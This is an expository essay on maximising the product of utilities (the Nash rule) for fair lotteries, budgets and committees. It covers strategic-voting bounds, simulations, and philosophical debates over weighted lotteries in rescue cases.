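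The Nash lottery is always in the core. If a group of s of the n people could break away with a lottery that gave its members utilities of v_i, then (s/n)v_i would be at least U_i for every member and greater for at least one. Each ratio v_i/U_i would then be at least n/s, and at least one would be larger, so the group's s ratios would add up to more than n. This is impossible, because the test limits the sum to n for lotteries as well as for single options.

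The lottery is also *decomposable*, meaning it can be split into n equal shares so that each person's share goes only to options that person likes. The votes in Cover's procedure provide this split once the probabilities stop changing, because each person votes only for options they like and the votes add up to the lottery. For example, person 2 in the club gives a third of a vote to a and two thirds to b.

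We can read these votes as payments in a market where prices differ from person to person because everyone shares the same outcome. Person 1 pays 3/4 for one unit of probability on a, and person 2 pays 1/4. Economists call such a division a *Lindahl equilibrium*.

### Adding money to the pool

Decomposability matters more when people contribute their own money. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation, and Brandl and colleagues report that more than 10 million did so in 2017, for a total of over €300 million. Because each taxpayer names only one organisation, two taxpayers may fund different organisations when both would have been happy with a third one. Brandl and colleagues propose asking each taxpayer for a list of organisations and maximising the product of taxpayers' utilities, each raised to the power of that person's contribution.

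If the four club members contribute €1 each, spending on a is €1.33 and spending on b is €2.67. If person 1 adds another euro, the product becomes q²(1 − q)², so each option gets half of the €5. Spending on a rises by €1.17, more than person 1 added, because person 2's euro is now split equally between the two options.

Brandl and colleagues prove that when someone gives more, spending on the projects they like always rises by at least the extra amount. Here is the argument for a small gift, without some technical details. Let M be the pool, C_i person i's contribution, g the share of the pool that goes to projects the donor likes, and dM the gift.

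1. The old division maximised the weighted sum of logarithms, so a small change in the shares has no first-order benefit to the existing contributions. It has a second-order cost of ½ Σ C_i r_i², where r_i is the fraction by which person i's utility changes. The gift adds a benefit of dM times the donor's own r.
2. As a trial, increase the share of every project the donor likes by a fraction t and reduce every other share by a fraction tg/(1 − g). Everyone's r_i lies between these two limits, and the average, weighted by contributions, is zero. The average of r_i² is therefore at most t²g/(1 − g). With the best choice of t, the trial gains at least ½ (dM)²(1 − g)/(Mg).
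3. The best possible change gains at least as much. Its cost must be half its first-order benefit, since otherwise a slightly larger or smaller change in the same direction would do better. Its gain is therefore at most ½ dM × dg/g, where dg is the change in g.
4. Comparing the two gains shows that dg is at least (1 − g)dM/M. Spending on projects the donor does not like is M(1 − g), which changes by (1 − g)dM − M dg. This is zero or negative.

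When a donor adds a small amount dM to the pool, total spending on the projects the donor dislikes does not rise, so the projects the donor likes gain at least dM between them. The same holds for a larger gift, because it can be treated as a series of small ones.

The guarantee is weaker when people like some projects more than others. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, two donors give 1 unit each. The first cares only about a, while the second gets a value of 1 per unit from a and 3 per unit from b. The product is largest with 1.5 on a and 0.5 on b, which gives the second donor a utility of 3. If each had paid for their favourite, the second donor would have had 4. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can always ensure that donors gain as much as they would by adding the same money to their favourite project. Maximising the product is therefore better suited to a tax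 scheme, where the alternative is to leave the money with the treasury, than to a club of donors who can give on their own.

### Why the logarithm

Could the organiser give groups the same protection by maximising Σ f(U_i) for some other increasing function f of each person's utility U_i? A basic test of group fairness, *unanimous fair share*, says that if s of the n people have identical preferences, each of them should have at least an s/n chance of an outcome they like.

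Consider three groups that make up fractions x, y and z of the population, and suppose each likes one option that nobody else likes. The guaranteed chances add up to 1, so each group must get exactly its fraction. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one group's option to another's has no first-order effect, so

x f'(x) = y f'(y)

where f' is the slope of f. This has to hold for any two fractions that add up to less than 1. Any two fractions can be compared with a third that is small enough, so x f'(x) must be the same number c throughout. The slope is then c/x, and f is c times the logarithm plus a constant. Brandl and colleagues credit Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong with this result, from 2002. Heitzig and colleagues prove a similar one for the power of groups to secure an option's chances by how they vote.

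Other functions can give a group less than its proportional share even when there are only two groups. Suppose three people like only a and one likes only b. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the U_i puts 90% on a and 10% on b, so the minority gets less than its quarter. Minimising the sum of 1/U_i, the α = 2 case of the earlier family, puts 63% on a and 37% on b, so the majority gets less than its three quarters.

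The result covers only rules that maximise a sum, so other rules can also be fair. For example, the *conditional utilitarian rule* draws one person at random and chooses the most popular option that person likes, and it also passes the test. In the club it gives b 75%, because person 2's quarter of the probability goes entirely to the more popular evening.

### When more support lowers an option's chance

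Most voters would expect an option to do better if more people approve of it. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues note that the Nash rule can violate this expectation (*Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, 2024). Here is an example with four options and 402 people.

| Liked options | Number of people |
|---|---|
| a and c | 100 |
| b and d | 100 |
| b and c | 50 |
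| a and d | 150 |
| c only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |

The Nash lottery gives outcome *a* a probability of 37.1%. If the person who likes only *b* approves of *a* as well, that probability drops to 31.4%.

The four large groups keep the combined probability of a and c close to a half, and that of b and c close to a quarter. If c rises, a and b must each fall by about the same amount. At first the last voter has only a 12.9% chance of a liked outcome, so raising b adds a lot to the sum of logarithms. Once this voter also approves of a, the same lottery would give them a liked outcome half the time, and raising their chance adds much less. Raising the chance of the person who likes only c now adds more, so c rises and a falls. The example disproves a conjecture by Heitzig and colleagues that raising an option's rating never lowers its chance.

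Raising the rating of one option can also help another option that the voter dislikes. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, one person rates three options 1/2, 1/6 and 0, and another rates them 0, 3/4 and 1. The options get probabilities 1/4, 3/4 and 0. If the first person raises the 1/2 to 1, the probabilities become 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the option this person rates at zero goes from no chance to 1/2. The higher rating makes the middle option a worse compromise by comparison, so it drops out and each person's favourite gets half the probability.

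Merging electorates can have odd effects too. Suppose two districts with 100 voters each choose between a, b and c.

| Liked options | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 56 | 0 |
| a and c | 0 | 52 |
| a only | 3 | 8 |
| b only | 1 | 35 |
| c only | 40 | 5 |

Option a gets the highest probability in both districts, 45% in the first and 40% in the second. If the districts vote together, it gets 31% and comes last, behind b with 32% and c with 37%. Most of a's supporters in the first district are equally happy with b, which many people in the second district insist on. Something similar happens with c.

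Aziz and colleagues propose a simpler method, the *maximum payment rule*, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget. The option with the most supporters receives their entire shares, those voters drop out, and the process repeats with the rest. An extra approval never lowers an option's share, and voters can check the result by hand. The rule guarantees groups half of average fair share, and it can be inefficient.

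### Hiding approval of popular options

The last voter in the 402-person example likes both a and b but does better by approving only b. This raises the chance that a or b is chosen from 38% with an honest ballot to 50%.

In a smaller example, 20 people choose between x, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Nine like only x, eight like all three y options, and three each like x and a different y option. Ann, one of these three, likes x and y₁. If everyone is honest, x gets 57% and the y options share the rest. If they share it equally, Ann has about a 71% chance of an outcome she likes. If she claims to like only y₁, the calculation counts only y₁ as satisfying her. The eight people who like all three y options lose nothing if y₁ replaces y₂ and y₃. The lottery becomes 55% for x and 45% for y₁, so Ann is certain to get an outcome she likes.

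This profile comes from Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, who prove in this paper from May 2026 that a lie can at most double a person's utility under the Nash rule. The proof compares the lottery after the lie with the honest one. By the same argument that limited the loss in the partial allocation mechanism, one person's presence can cut the product of the others' utilities to no less than 1/e of its maximum. So if R_j is the ratio of person j's utility after the lie to their utility before, the product of the R_j for the other n − 1 people is at least 1/e. An average is never less than the corresponding geometric mean, so these ratios add up to at least

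(n − 1) e^(−1/(n−1)) > n − 2

By the percentage test, all n ratios, including the liar's, add up to at most n, so the liar's own ratio is below 2. A group that lies together also cannot more than double the utility of every member.

No rule that meets average fair share can guarantee a limit below 2 on the gain from lying, and neither can any rule that maximises Σ f(U_i) for a strictly concave f, one whose slope keeps falling. For leximin, the largest possible gain grows with the number of options, and for the maximum payment rule it grows with the number of voters. An earlier theorem that the paper cites shows that an efficient rule under which nobody can gain by lying must sometimes leave a person with no chance of an outcome they like.

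Aziz, Lederer and Vollen also simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 options. Under the Nash rule, someone could gain by lying in practically every election. The voter with the most to gain could raise their utility by 11% to 18% on average, depending on how the simulation generated preferences, compared with over 70% under leximin. Finding the best lie required knowing everyone else's ballot, so a typical voter would have much less to gain.

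An organiser might deter lying by excluding people from anything they claimed to dislike, as a gym can turn away members who said they could not attend. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove in *Fair mixing* that with such exclusion nobody can gain by lying under leximin, but under the Nash rule someone can sometimes gain by pretending to like an extra option. Their example has 860 people, and a computer search found one with 36. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, nobody can gain by lying even without exclusion, but the rule is not efficient. For the five people in the average fair share example, it gives 20% to a, 10% each to b and c, and 60% to d. Moving the combined 20% from b and c to a and d, half to each, would help the fifth person and hurt nobody.

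### Budgets with an ideal mix

The incentive to lie disappears if people want a particular mix of options. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies people who each have an ideal division of a budget and judge the actual division by the item that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share. Economists call these *Leontief utilities*. Someone who wants to divide a conference's time 10%, 40% and 50% between three countries would give zero to any programme that leaves out the first country.

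Suppose one person's ideal is 80% for the first item and 20% for the second, and another's is 80% for the first and 20% for the third. The product is largest at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives each person five sixths of what they want. If the first person claims an ideal of 82% and 18%, the division becomes 68%, 15% and 17%. The second item then gets only three quarters of the share this person really wants, down from five sixths, so the lie leaves them worse off.

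Brandt and colleagues prove that when people have such preferences, no group can gain by lying under the Nash rule. The Nash rule is also the only one that combines this property with a version of the core. If people instead judge a budget by adding up how far each item is from its ideal share, no rule can be efficient, immune to lying and even minimally fair all at once. The positive result applies to budgets and timetables, but it is of little use for a lottery that picks only one option, because any option on its own would score zero for someone who wants a mix.

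### Committees

In a committee election, no candidate can take more than one seat, a limit that a lottery over single outcomes does not have. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, September 2026) shows that maximising the product under this limit can produce a result outside the core.

In their example, three voters fill three seats, and candidates can receive fractions of a seat. Voter 1 likes candidates 1 and 3, voter 2 likes 1 and 4, and voter 3 likes 2 and 5. Maximising the product gives whole seats to candidates 1 and 2 and a third of a seat to each of the others, so the candidates each voter likes hold 4/3 seats in total. But voters 1 and 2 make up two thirds of the electorate, so they are entitled to two seats. If they gave one to candidate 1 and split the other equally between candidates 3 and 4, the candidates each of these two voters likes would hold 3/2 seats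 in total.

The problem arises because candidate 1 is popular and already satisfies two voters, so maximising the product favours voter 3 when dividing the remaining seats. Goel and colleagues correct this by giving popular candidates less weight. If a seat for candidate 1 counts half as much as other seats, the product is largest when candidates 1 and 2 have whole seats and candidates 3 and 4 have half each, and this allocation is in the core. The discount changes the result because it multiplies only part of each voter's utility.

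Goel and colleagues allow discounts only for candidates who get a full seat, and prove that suitable discounts exist under a mild condition on the ballots. If candidates cannot share seats, nobody knows whether a committee in the core always exists, but Goel and colleagues prove that one does when there are at most eight voters.

### Simulated and real voters

A group that uses the Nash lottery will sometimes carry out an option that most of its members dislike. To estimate how much groups lose as a result, Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost three million group decisions under ten voting methods. In some simulations, each voter valued each option at random. In others, voters formed blocs with similar tastes or preferred options close to their own political position. The simulated voters could be lazy, honest or strategic, and they could respond to opinion polls and change their ballots.

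The simulations also included *MaxParC*, which Heitzig and colleagues designed to overcome what they see as drawbacks of the Nash lottery, such as its reliance on a computer. In MaxParC, a rating of 13 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve of it. After working out who approves of what, the method applies the conditional utilitarian rule. Voters can therefore support a compromise without risking that others will take advantage of them.

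| | Nash lottery | MaxParC |
|---|---|---|
| Average voter satisfaction | 61% | 61% |
| Randomness, compared with drawing one ballot | 77% | 56% |
| Average probability of the likeliest winner | 56% | 69% |
| Decisions with a certain winner | 11% | 19% |

A voter's satisfaction is 0% if their least preferred option wins and 100% if their favourite wins. Satisfaction averaged about 67% under four common majority methods, including plurality voting (the option with the most votes wins), and 57% when one random ballot decided. Randomness is the Shannon entropy of the lottery, which is zero when the winner is certain.

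The majority methods also produced somewhat more total welfare on average. They did best when voters and options had political positions, because an option near the centre often suited most people better than a lottery. When voters' valuations were random, the lotteries did better on a measure that accounts for inequality.

Heitzig and colleagues conclude that fairness requires only a small loss of welfare. They simulated decisions under MaxParC and under range voting, which picks the option with the highest total rating. In over three quarters of these decisions, the gap in utility between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference in average utility between the two methods. But a lottery equalises expected utilities, and after the draw some people still have to live with an option they dislike. In an earlier version of the work, *Efficient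 democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) recommend such methods mainly for frequent, everyday decisions, where good and bad luck even out. They note that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing one for each of many small decisions would be more reasonable.

Heitzig and colleagues also tested how real people felt about leaving decisions to chance, but compared plurality voting with MaxParC, not the Nash lottery. In their online experiment, 616 participants voted in groups of five on how to divide money. They used each method for eight rounds and then chose one for the last two. Only 32% chose MaxParC, although over 68% agreed that it was fair. The researchers had calculated that about 45% would choose it if everyone understood the game and cared only about their own earnings.

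Participants who found MaxParC difficult were more likely to choose plurality voting, as were those whose interests usually matched the majority's. More risk-averse people were less likely to choose plurality voting, the opposite of what Heitzig and colleagues had predicted. The experiment is a limited guide to how a real club or council would react, because about half of the rounds included at least one simulated player and the analysis left out 420 people who had failed an attention check. The Nash lottery might be even less popular than MaxParC, since it relies more on chance and voters cannot check the result by hand.

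## Rescue cases and the strength of claims

A club that draws lots for its meeting evenings can expect luck to even out over the year, but a rescue happens once and whoever loses the draw dies, so a rescuer needs a strong reason to draw lots. Broome argued in 1984 that a utilitarian approach, which is based on total benefit, cannot determine when fairness requires a random choice, and his own theory starts from claims instead.

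### Strength of claim as the weight

For Broome, a person's claim to a good is a reason for giving it to them that is also a duty owed to them. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's central principle that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A rescue can't be divided into shares, so the principle has to be applied to each person's chance of being rescued.

Sharadin writes the rule as a formula. If S_i is the strength of person i's claim to a single good, then

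p_i = S_i / (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n)

If each person's weight is the strength of their claim, maximising the weighted product for one place gives people chances in proportion to those strengths. If Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, weights of 2 and 1 give her a chance of 2/3 and him 1/3. If the organiser enters the strengths as utilities instead, they don't affect the chances, and Ann and Bryant each get one half.

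Even with the right weights, the product measures more than fairness. Broome thinks fairness is purely comparative, so giving nothing to two people with equal claims would be perfectly fair, and tossing a coin only second best. The organiser still shouldn't waste the good, because there is a separate requirement to satisfy claims. The product rates giving nobody a chance as the worst option, so it combines both requirements in a single number. According to Piller, Broome thinks that no algorithm can do this and that we have to judge each situation on its merits.

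### Where the weights come from

Broome leaves open what creates a claim. Needs, rights and debts of gratitude all can, but many good reasons for helping someone are not claims. The remdesivir lottery, for example, favoured frontline essential workers. If the aim was to repay them for the risks they had taken, this reflected a claim. If the aim was to get nurses back to work, the reason was the benefit to other patients, which gave the nurses no stronger claim than anyone else.

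The organiser also has to decide what people have a claim to. In Piller's comparison of young and old patients, a young patient has the stronger claim to treatment if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life. If ill people instead have a claim to medical care, age does not affect the weights, however many more years the young patient would gain.

The organiser also needs numbers for the strengths of the claims. Sharadin discusses an objection from James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who imagine that Ann needs a medicine to save her life and Bryant needs it to save a finger. Ann's claim is clearly stronger, but nobody can calculate how much stronger. Sharadin replies that the rule needs only the ratio between the claims, which we sometimes know. If two patients will both die without the medicine, their claims are equal, even if we cannot put a figure on either. He adds that a theory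 of fairness covers what to do with the strengths of claims and does not have to supply them.

That defends the theory, but the organiser still has to choose a ratio. A poor guess does little harm when the claims are close. Using weights of 3 to 1 when the true ratio is 2 to 1 lowers the product by as much as losing less than 2% of the place. Using 100 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1 is as bad as losing 12% of the place, and cuts the chance of the person with the weaker claim from 9% to 1%.

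The philosopher Brad Hooker uses the example of the life and the finger to object to weighted lotteries themselves. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give Bryant roughly one chance in a thousand of having his finger saved, and Hooker asks why anyone should take even that risk with Ann's life. Piller shares the worry but denies that Broome's theory recommends a lottery here, because the lottery would avoid a slight unfairness to Bryant at the risk of a much greater one to Ann. He thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea when one claim is only slightly stronger than the other.

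Maximising the weighted product cannot make this switch, because it gives a positive chance to everyone with a positive weight. An organiser who agrees with Piller has to decide which claims are too weak to count and exclude them before calculating anything.

### Two light passengers or one heavy one

Segal asks which measure of social welfare would give people chances in proportion to their claims. He first measures a claim by the size of the benefit. As earlier sections showed, maximising the sum of the square roots of expected utilities then gives two people chances in proportion to their claims, while maximising the unweighted product gives each a chance of one half.

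Segal proves that the sum of square roots is the only measure that always makes chances proportional to benefits, apart from measures that rank outcomes identically. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Let v_i be the benefit to person i and U_i their expected utility. Since U_i/v_i is person i's chance, the possible utilities satisfy Σ U_i/v_i = 1.
2. Chances in proportion to benefits give U_i = v_i²/Σ v_j, so v_i is proportional to √U_i.
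3. At the best point, the rate at which welfare rises with U_i must be proportional to 1/v_i, and therefore to 1/√U_i.
4. Any combination of positive utilities is the best point for some set of benefits, so step 3 holds everywhere. The sum of square roots has exactly these slopes, apart from a common factor.

Segal then measures claims by how much of a resource people need. A boat can carry 200 pounds and make one trip. Two people weigh 100 pounds each and a third weighs 200, so the rescuer can save either the two light people or the heavy one. Each light person needs half as much of the boat as the heavy one, which suggests a claim twice as strong and therefore twice the chance. If the light pair's chance is p, the product of the three people's chances is p × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 2/3. The sum of the square roots of their chances, 2√p + √(1 − p), is largest when p is 0.8.

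The philosopher Frances Kamm has suggested *proportional chances*, like those produced by maximising the product. In a choice between saving five people and saving one, the five would have a 5/6 chance of being saved and the one would have a 1/6 chance.

Segal's second uniqueness result (see the second section) is that only the product, or an equivalent measure, always gives person i a chance of 1/(n a_i) when they need a fraction a_i of the boat. At those chances, a_i is proportional to 1/p_i, so welfare must rise with each p_i at a rate proportional to 1/p_i, as the sum of logarithms does. The result assumes that nobody needs less than 1/n of the boat, because the formula would otherwise give them a chance above 1.

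Segal also describes a boat that can carry 14,000 pounds. Waiting for it are 50 people who weigh 100 pounds each, 80 who weigh 150 and 70 who weigh 200. If we ignore the few pounds that a trip might leave unused, the rules compare as follows.

| Aim | Chance at 100 lb | Chance at 150 lb | Chance at 200 lb | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 90 |
| Largest product | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 97 |
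| Largest sum of square roots | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 104 |
| Most survivors | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 110 |

Without a cap, the square-root rule would give the lightest people a chance of 1.01. Water-filling holds their chance at 1 and shares out the rest.

Running such a lottery is harder than Segal suggests. In another example, 200 people weigh 100 pounds each, 100 people weigh 200 pounds each, and the boat can carry 10,000 pounds. To give the light and heavy people chances of 3/8 and 1/8, he proposes an urn with three balls for each light person and one for each heavy person. Drawing balls one at a time always makes the chances more even than the numbers of balls, as it did for the four patients, so the actual chances would be about 36% and 14%.

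For the small boat, Segal prefers to give the two light people a 0.8 chance of rescue rather than 2/3. He imagines an initial draw in which each light person has a 0.4 chance of winning and the heavy person has 0.2. If either light person wins, the boat has room for the other, so each has a total chance of 0.8. He compares this with two patients who need the same dose of a drug, which would save the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4. If their chances of getting the dose are 2/3 and 1/3, their chances of survival are 1/3 and 1/12, a ratio of 4 to 1, as in the boat.

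This argument counts the light people's advantage twice. Each light person's chance is already doubled because there is room for both of them, and it isn't obvious why each should also have twice the heavy person's chance in the initial draw. If all three have an equal chance in that draw, the light pair has a 2/3 chance of rescue, the same as when the product is maximised.

### When the boat gets bigger

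Segal's main objections to the product come from cases with larger groups. Suppose a volcano is about to erupt on an island with 100 people at the north end and 50 at the south. A boat can make one trip to one end. If it has too few seats for everyone there, the crew draws lots.

| Seats | Product: chance of going north | Each northerner's chance | Each southerner's chance | Square roots: chance of going north | Each northerner's chance | Each southerner's chance |
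|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With 50 seats, the boat fills up wherever it goes, and both rules give everyone the same chance. Every seat beyond 50 is useful only in the north, so the bigger the boat, the more extra lives it saves by going north instead of south. Segal therefore expects the chance of going north to rise. Maximising the product keeps it at 2/3, because the number of seats only multiplies each northerner's chance by a constant. He concludes that the product does not capture what it means to treat people in proportion to their claims.

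His other case has 1,001 islands, one with 1,000 people and the others with one person each. A boat with 1,000 seats can visit only one island. The product is largest when the boat goes to the crowded island with probability 1/2 and to each of the others with probability 1/2,000, so half the time it rescues only one person. Under the square-root rule, the boat goes to the crowded island with probability 1,000/1,001.

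### How well the product survives these cases

A defender of the product can say that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the *probability*, whatever others can do with theirs. On the volcanic island, each of the 150 people controls 1/150 of the probability. The 100 northerners direct their shares north and the 50 southerners direct theirs south. A bigger boat makes each northerner's share more valuable, but it doesn't entitle the northerners to anyone else's share.

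This is a good answer to the first objection. Under the square-root rule, replacing a 50-seat boat with a 100-seat one cuts each southerner's chance from 1/3 to 1/5, although the new boat can do everything the old one could. The southerners could reasonably complain that an improvement has made them worse off. Segal can reply that the product wastes seats, since the 100-seat boat saves 83 people on average under the product and 90 under the square-root rule.

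The answer is much less convincing for the 1,001 islands. Each person who lives alone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of rescue under the product, and about a one in a million chance under the square-root rule. Keeping the larger chance saves, on average, about half a life among these 1,000 people and loses 499 lives on the crowded island. An equal share of probability might be a sensible entitlement when a television channel divides its hours between languages, but it is hard to accept when it means losing so many lives.

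Another reply is to choose weights that reflect capacity. Suppose each person's weight is the number of people a trip to their island would save. With 75 seats, each northerner has a weight of 75 and each southerner a weight of 50. The totals are 7,500 for the north and 2,500 for the south, so the boat goes north with probability 0.75. On the crowded island, 1,000 people with a weight of 1,000 each have a total of a million, against 1,000 for everyone else, so the boat goes there with probability 1,000/1,001. These weights reproduce the square-root chances in all such cases, because both rules make an island's probability proportional to its population times the number of people the boat would save there.

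Segal's examples therefore don't refute the weighted product, but this defence gives up the idea that weights measure claims. A rescuer has more reason to go to an island with more people on it, but doesn't owe any one of them more because the others are there. The weights would also have to change with the size of the boat. And since we can get any positive chances for separate groups by choosing suitable weights, getting the right chances this way is no evidence for the product.

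Segal accepts that his rule has limits. In his example, two patients share 180 units of a drug. Suppose one needs one unit a day and the other now needs only two. If the hospital has to divide the drug at the start, under the square-root rule they live 120 and 30 days respectively. But if the drug arrives daily, Segal thinks the hospital should keep both alive for 60 days, because it faces the same decision every morning and should give the same answer each time.

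### Saving five people or one

The choice between five people and one separates the main views more clearly.

| View | Chance for the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 3 |
| Proportional chances, or the unweighted product | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| Square roots | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Save the greater number | 1 | 5 |

Philosophers associate the coin toss with John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that a rescuer has no duty to save the greater number. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, says Taurek argued that we should toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, points out that Taurek said only what he himself would do. Taurek also thought it permissible to save a friend instead of five strangers out of personal preference, which would make little sense if a coin toss were a duty.

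Jens Timmermann's *individualist lottery* gives every person one ticket. The rescuer draws a ticket and saves its holder, along with everyone who can be saved with them. If the choice is between saving one person and saving five, each of the five has a 1/6 chance of being drawn and brings the other four, so each has a 5/6 chance of being saved. Saunders has defended weighted lotteries by appealing to both fairness and Pareto-optimality (efficiency). This defence fits Timmermann's procedure well, because the draw treats everyone equally and, once it has picked one of the five, leaving the other four behind would help nobody.

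Broome rejects proportional chances in this case, although his theory supports them when there is one good and claims are unequal. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, since all six people have equal claims and should have equal chances. But he thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good outweighs fairness. *Numbers, Fairness and Charity* considers a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and reports that "nearly all of us" would save the five.

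So using claims as weights doesn't make the product match Broome's view when people share an outcome. Equal weights give the five a 5/6 chance of being saved, which he would consider neither fair nor the best thing to do. A defender can call 5/6 a compromise, but it is a fixed one, whereas on Broome's approach the case for overriding fairness can grow with the number of lives at stake until the rescuer should stop drawing lots.

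*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) examines and rejects two possible minimum standards for how much influence numbers should have in a lottery. One requires the largest groups together to have a better chance than all the smaller groups together. Suppose a rescuer can save either one group of 500 people or one of 500 separate pairs. If all 1,500 people have an equal influence on the draw, the large group has a 1/3 chance, so the rescuer will probably save only two people. This case closely resembles Segal's 1,001 islands, and it affects Kamm's and Timmermann's lotteries as much as maximising the product.

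The other standard requires any larger group to have a better chance than any smaller one. Suppose the rescuer can save any three of the people C1 to C4, or can save C5 and C6. C5 and C6 control a third of the probability, and the four possible groups of three share the rest, so each group of three has a chance of 1/6, which is lower than the pair's 1/3. Maximising the product gives the same result. This failure to meet the standard seems acceptable, because each of the first four people has a total chance of 1/2, while C5 and C6 each have 1/3.

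Tank and colleagues suggest comparing lotteries by degree instead. One possible score is the average number of people saved divided by the largest number the rescuer could save at once. For the 1,001 islands, the product scores 0.50 and the square-root rule 0.999. The score shows how much a lottery sacrifices, but the rescuer still has to decide how large a sacrifice is acceptable.

The product scores very well on this measure when groups overlap. In another of their examples, a rescuer can save the first 500 of 1,000 people, the last 500, or any two people. If the rescuer keeps drawing names while there is room, Timmermann's lottery saves only two people half the time, when the first two names come from different halves, and scores about 0.50. Gerard Vong's more elaborate lottery, which accounts for how the groups overlap, saves only two people a third of the time and scores 0.67.

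Maximising the product never saves only a pair. A coin toss between the two halves gives everyone a 1/2 chance of being saved, whereas a draw among the pairs would give each person a chance of 2 in 1,000, so putting any probability on pairs would make everyone worse off. The product scores 1 here, and each person's chance is twice what it would be under Timmermann's lottery.

### Small benefits to other people

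Kamm describes a runaway trolley that will kill one person on the left track or one on the right. If it goes right, it will also destroy some flowers that many people enjoy. She thinks the flowers should have no bearing on who dies, but Segal thinks they should count a little. If ten onlookers would each lose a thousandth of their utility when the flowers are destroyed, the trolley goes left with probability 0.504 under the square-root rule and 0.501 under the rule that maximises the product of utilities.

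These figures depend on the number of onlookers. With 1,000 onlookers, maximising the product sends the trolley left about 62% of the time, and with enough of them the person on the left would be almost certain to die.

Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend tossing a coin in a related case from Kamm, in which a rescuer can either save one person, or save another and also cure a sore throat. They argue that using the sore throat to break the tie would be disrespectful, because it would force someone to give up a 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

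An organiser can follow this advice and still use the product, by including only the two people whose lives are at stake. The flowers then multiply one person's utility by 0.999 whatever the chances, so the product is largest when each person has a chance of exactly one half. The square-root rule would still favour one side slightly. The equal split depends on leaving the onlookers out, and maximising the product does not settle whether to do that.

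### Whether a chance is worth anything to someone who loses

Henning doubts that rescuers have any duty to hold a lottery, even between two people with equal claims. He first argues against the idea that a chance of rescue partly satisfies a claim to rescue. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food. If a procedure hands out can openers before awarding the can, everyone has a reason to want an opener, but an opener doesn't benefit anyone who goes without the can. Henning thinks chances are similar. They help us work out what to expect from a procedure, but they are not an extra benefit.

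He supports this with an example in which a rescuer must choose between saving you and saving someone else. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you have no idea whose name it is, he thinks you have no self-interested reason to prefer the coin, although only the coin gives you a real chance.

Henning considers two other defences of lotteries. One is that a lottery keeps prejudice out of the decision, but he replies that other methods can do this too, such as saving the person whose birthday comes next. The other is that both people would agree to a lottery. He replies that they would have a self-interested reason to agree only if they expected worse treatment otherwise, and that consent under that kind of pressure doesn't justify much. He concludes that a rescuer may draw lots but may also just pick someone.

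If Henning is right, maximising the product loses its justification, because the product treats chances as if they were amounts of a good. Piller argues that Henning's criticism does not apply to Broome, whose view does not require chances to be benefits. Equal chances and equal results are different ways of treating people equally, and a lottery provides equal chances even though it does not provide equal results.

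Piller's reply supports using lotteries more than it supports maximising the product. If chances matter only as a form of equal or proportional treatment, fairness directly requires the proportional chances. We would still need a reason to evaluate every other set of chances by multiplying them, or to let a gain in one person's chance make up for a loss in another's.

### Why a logarithm rather than another curve

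In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more, morally, when that chance is low. If two patients need one kidney, raising a patient's chance from 0 to 1/2 does more good than raising it from 1/2 to 1. A coin toss is therefore better than giving the kidney to either patient outright.

This differs from Segal's approach, which uses expected utility rather than the chances of survival themselves. If one patient would benefit twice as much from surviving, taking the square root of each chance would still lead to a coin toss, whereas Segal's rule would favour that patient by 2 to 1. Maximising the product gives the same result either way, because the size of the benefit only multiplies the product by a constant.

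Stefánsson's argument requires only a function that rises more slowly as the chance grows, at least over most of the range. In a choice between saving four people and one, the square root, which he uses as an illustration, gives the four a chance of 0.94, while a logarithm would give them 0.8. The argument about the two patients gives no reason to prefer either function.

Another of Stefánsson's examples counts against the logarithm. A miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could raise the chances of survival of 100 other miners from 80% to 81%. Using square roots, the rescue adds 1 to the total and the safety work adds only 0.56, so the trapped miner comes first. But Stefánsson thinks this priority must have a limit, and that the money should go on safety if it could raise the chances of 10 million miners from 80% to 90%. Square roots give the same result,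 because the safety work would then add more than 500,000 to the total, compared with 1 for the rescue.

The logarithm sets no such limit if the choice is only between the two projects, because leaving the trapped miner with no chance makes the product zero. The rescue is then chosen however many other miners there are. Allowing a lottery between the projects almost removes this problem. With 10 million other miners, the product is largest when the trapped miner's chance of rescue is about one in a million. A mining company that had to commit its budget without a lottery would have to set the product aside.

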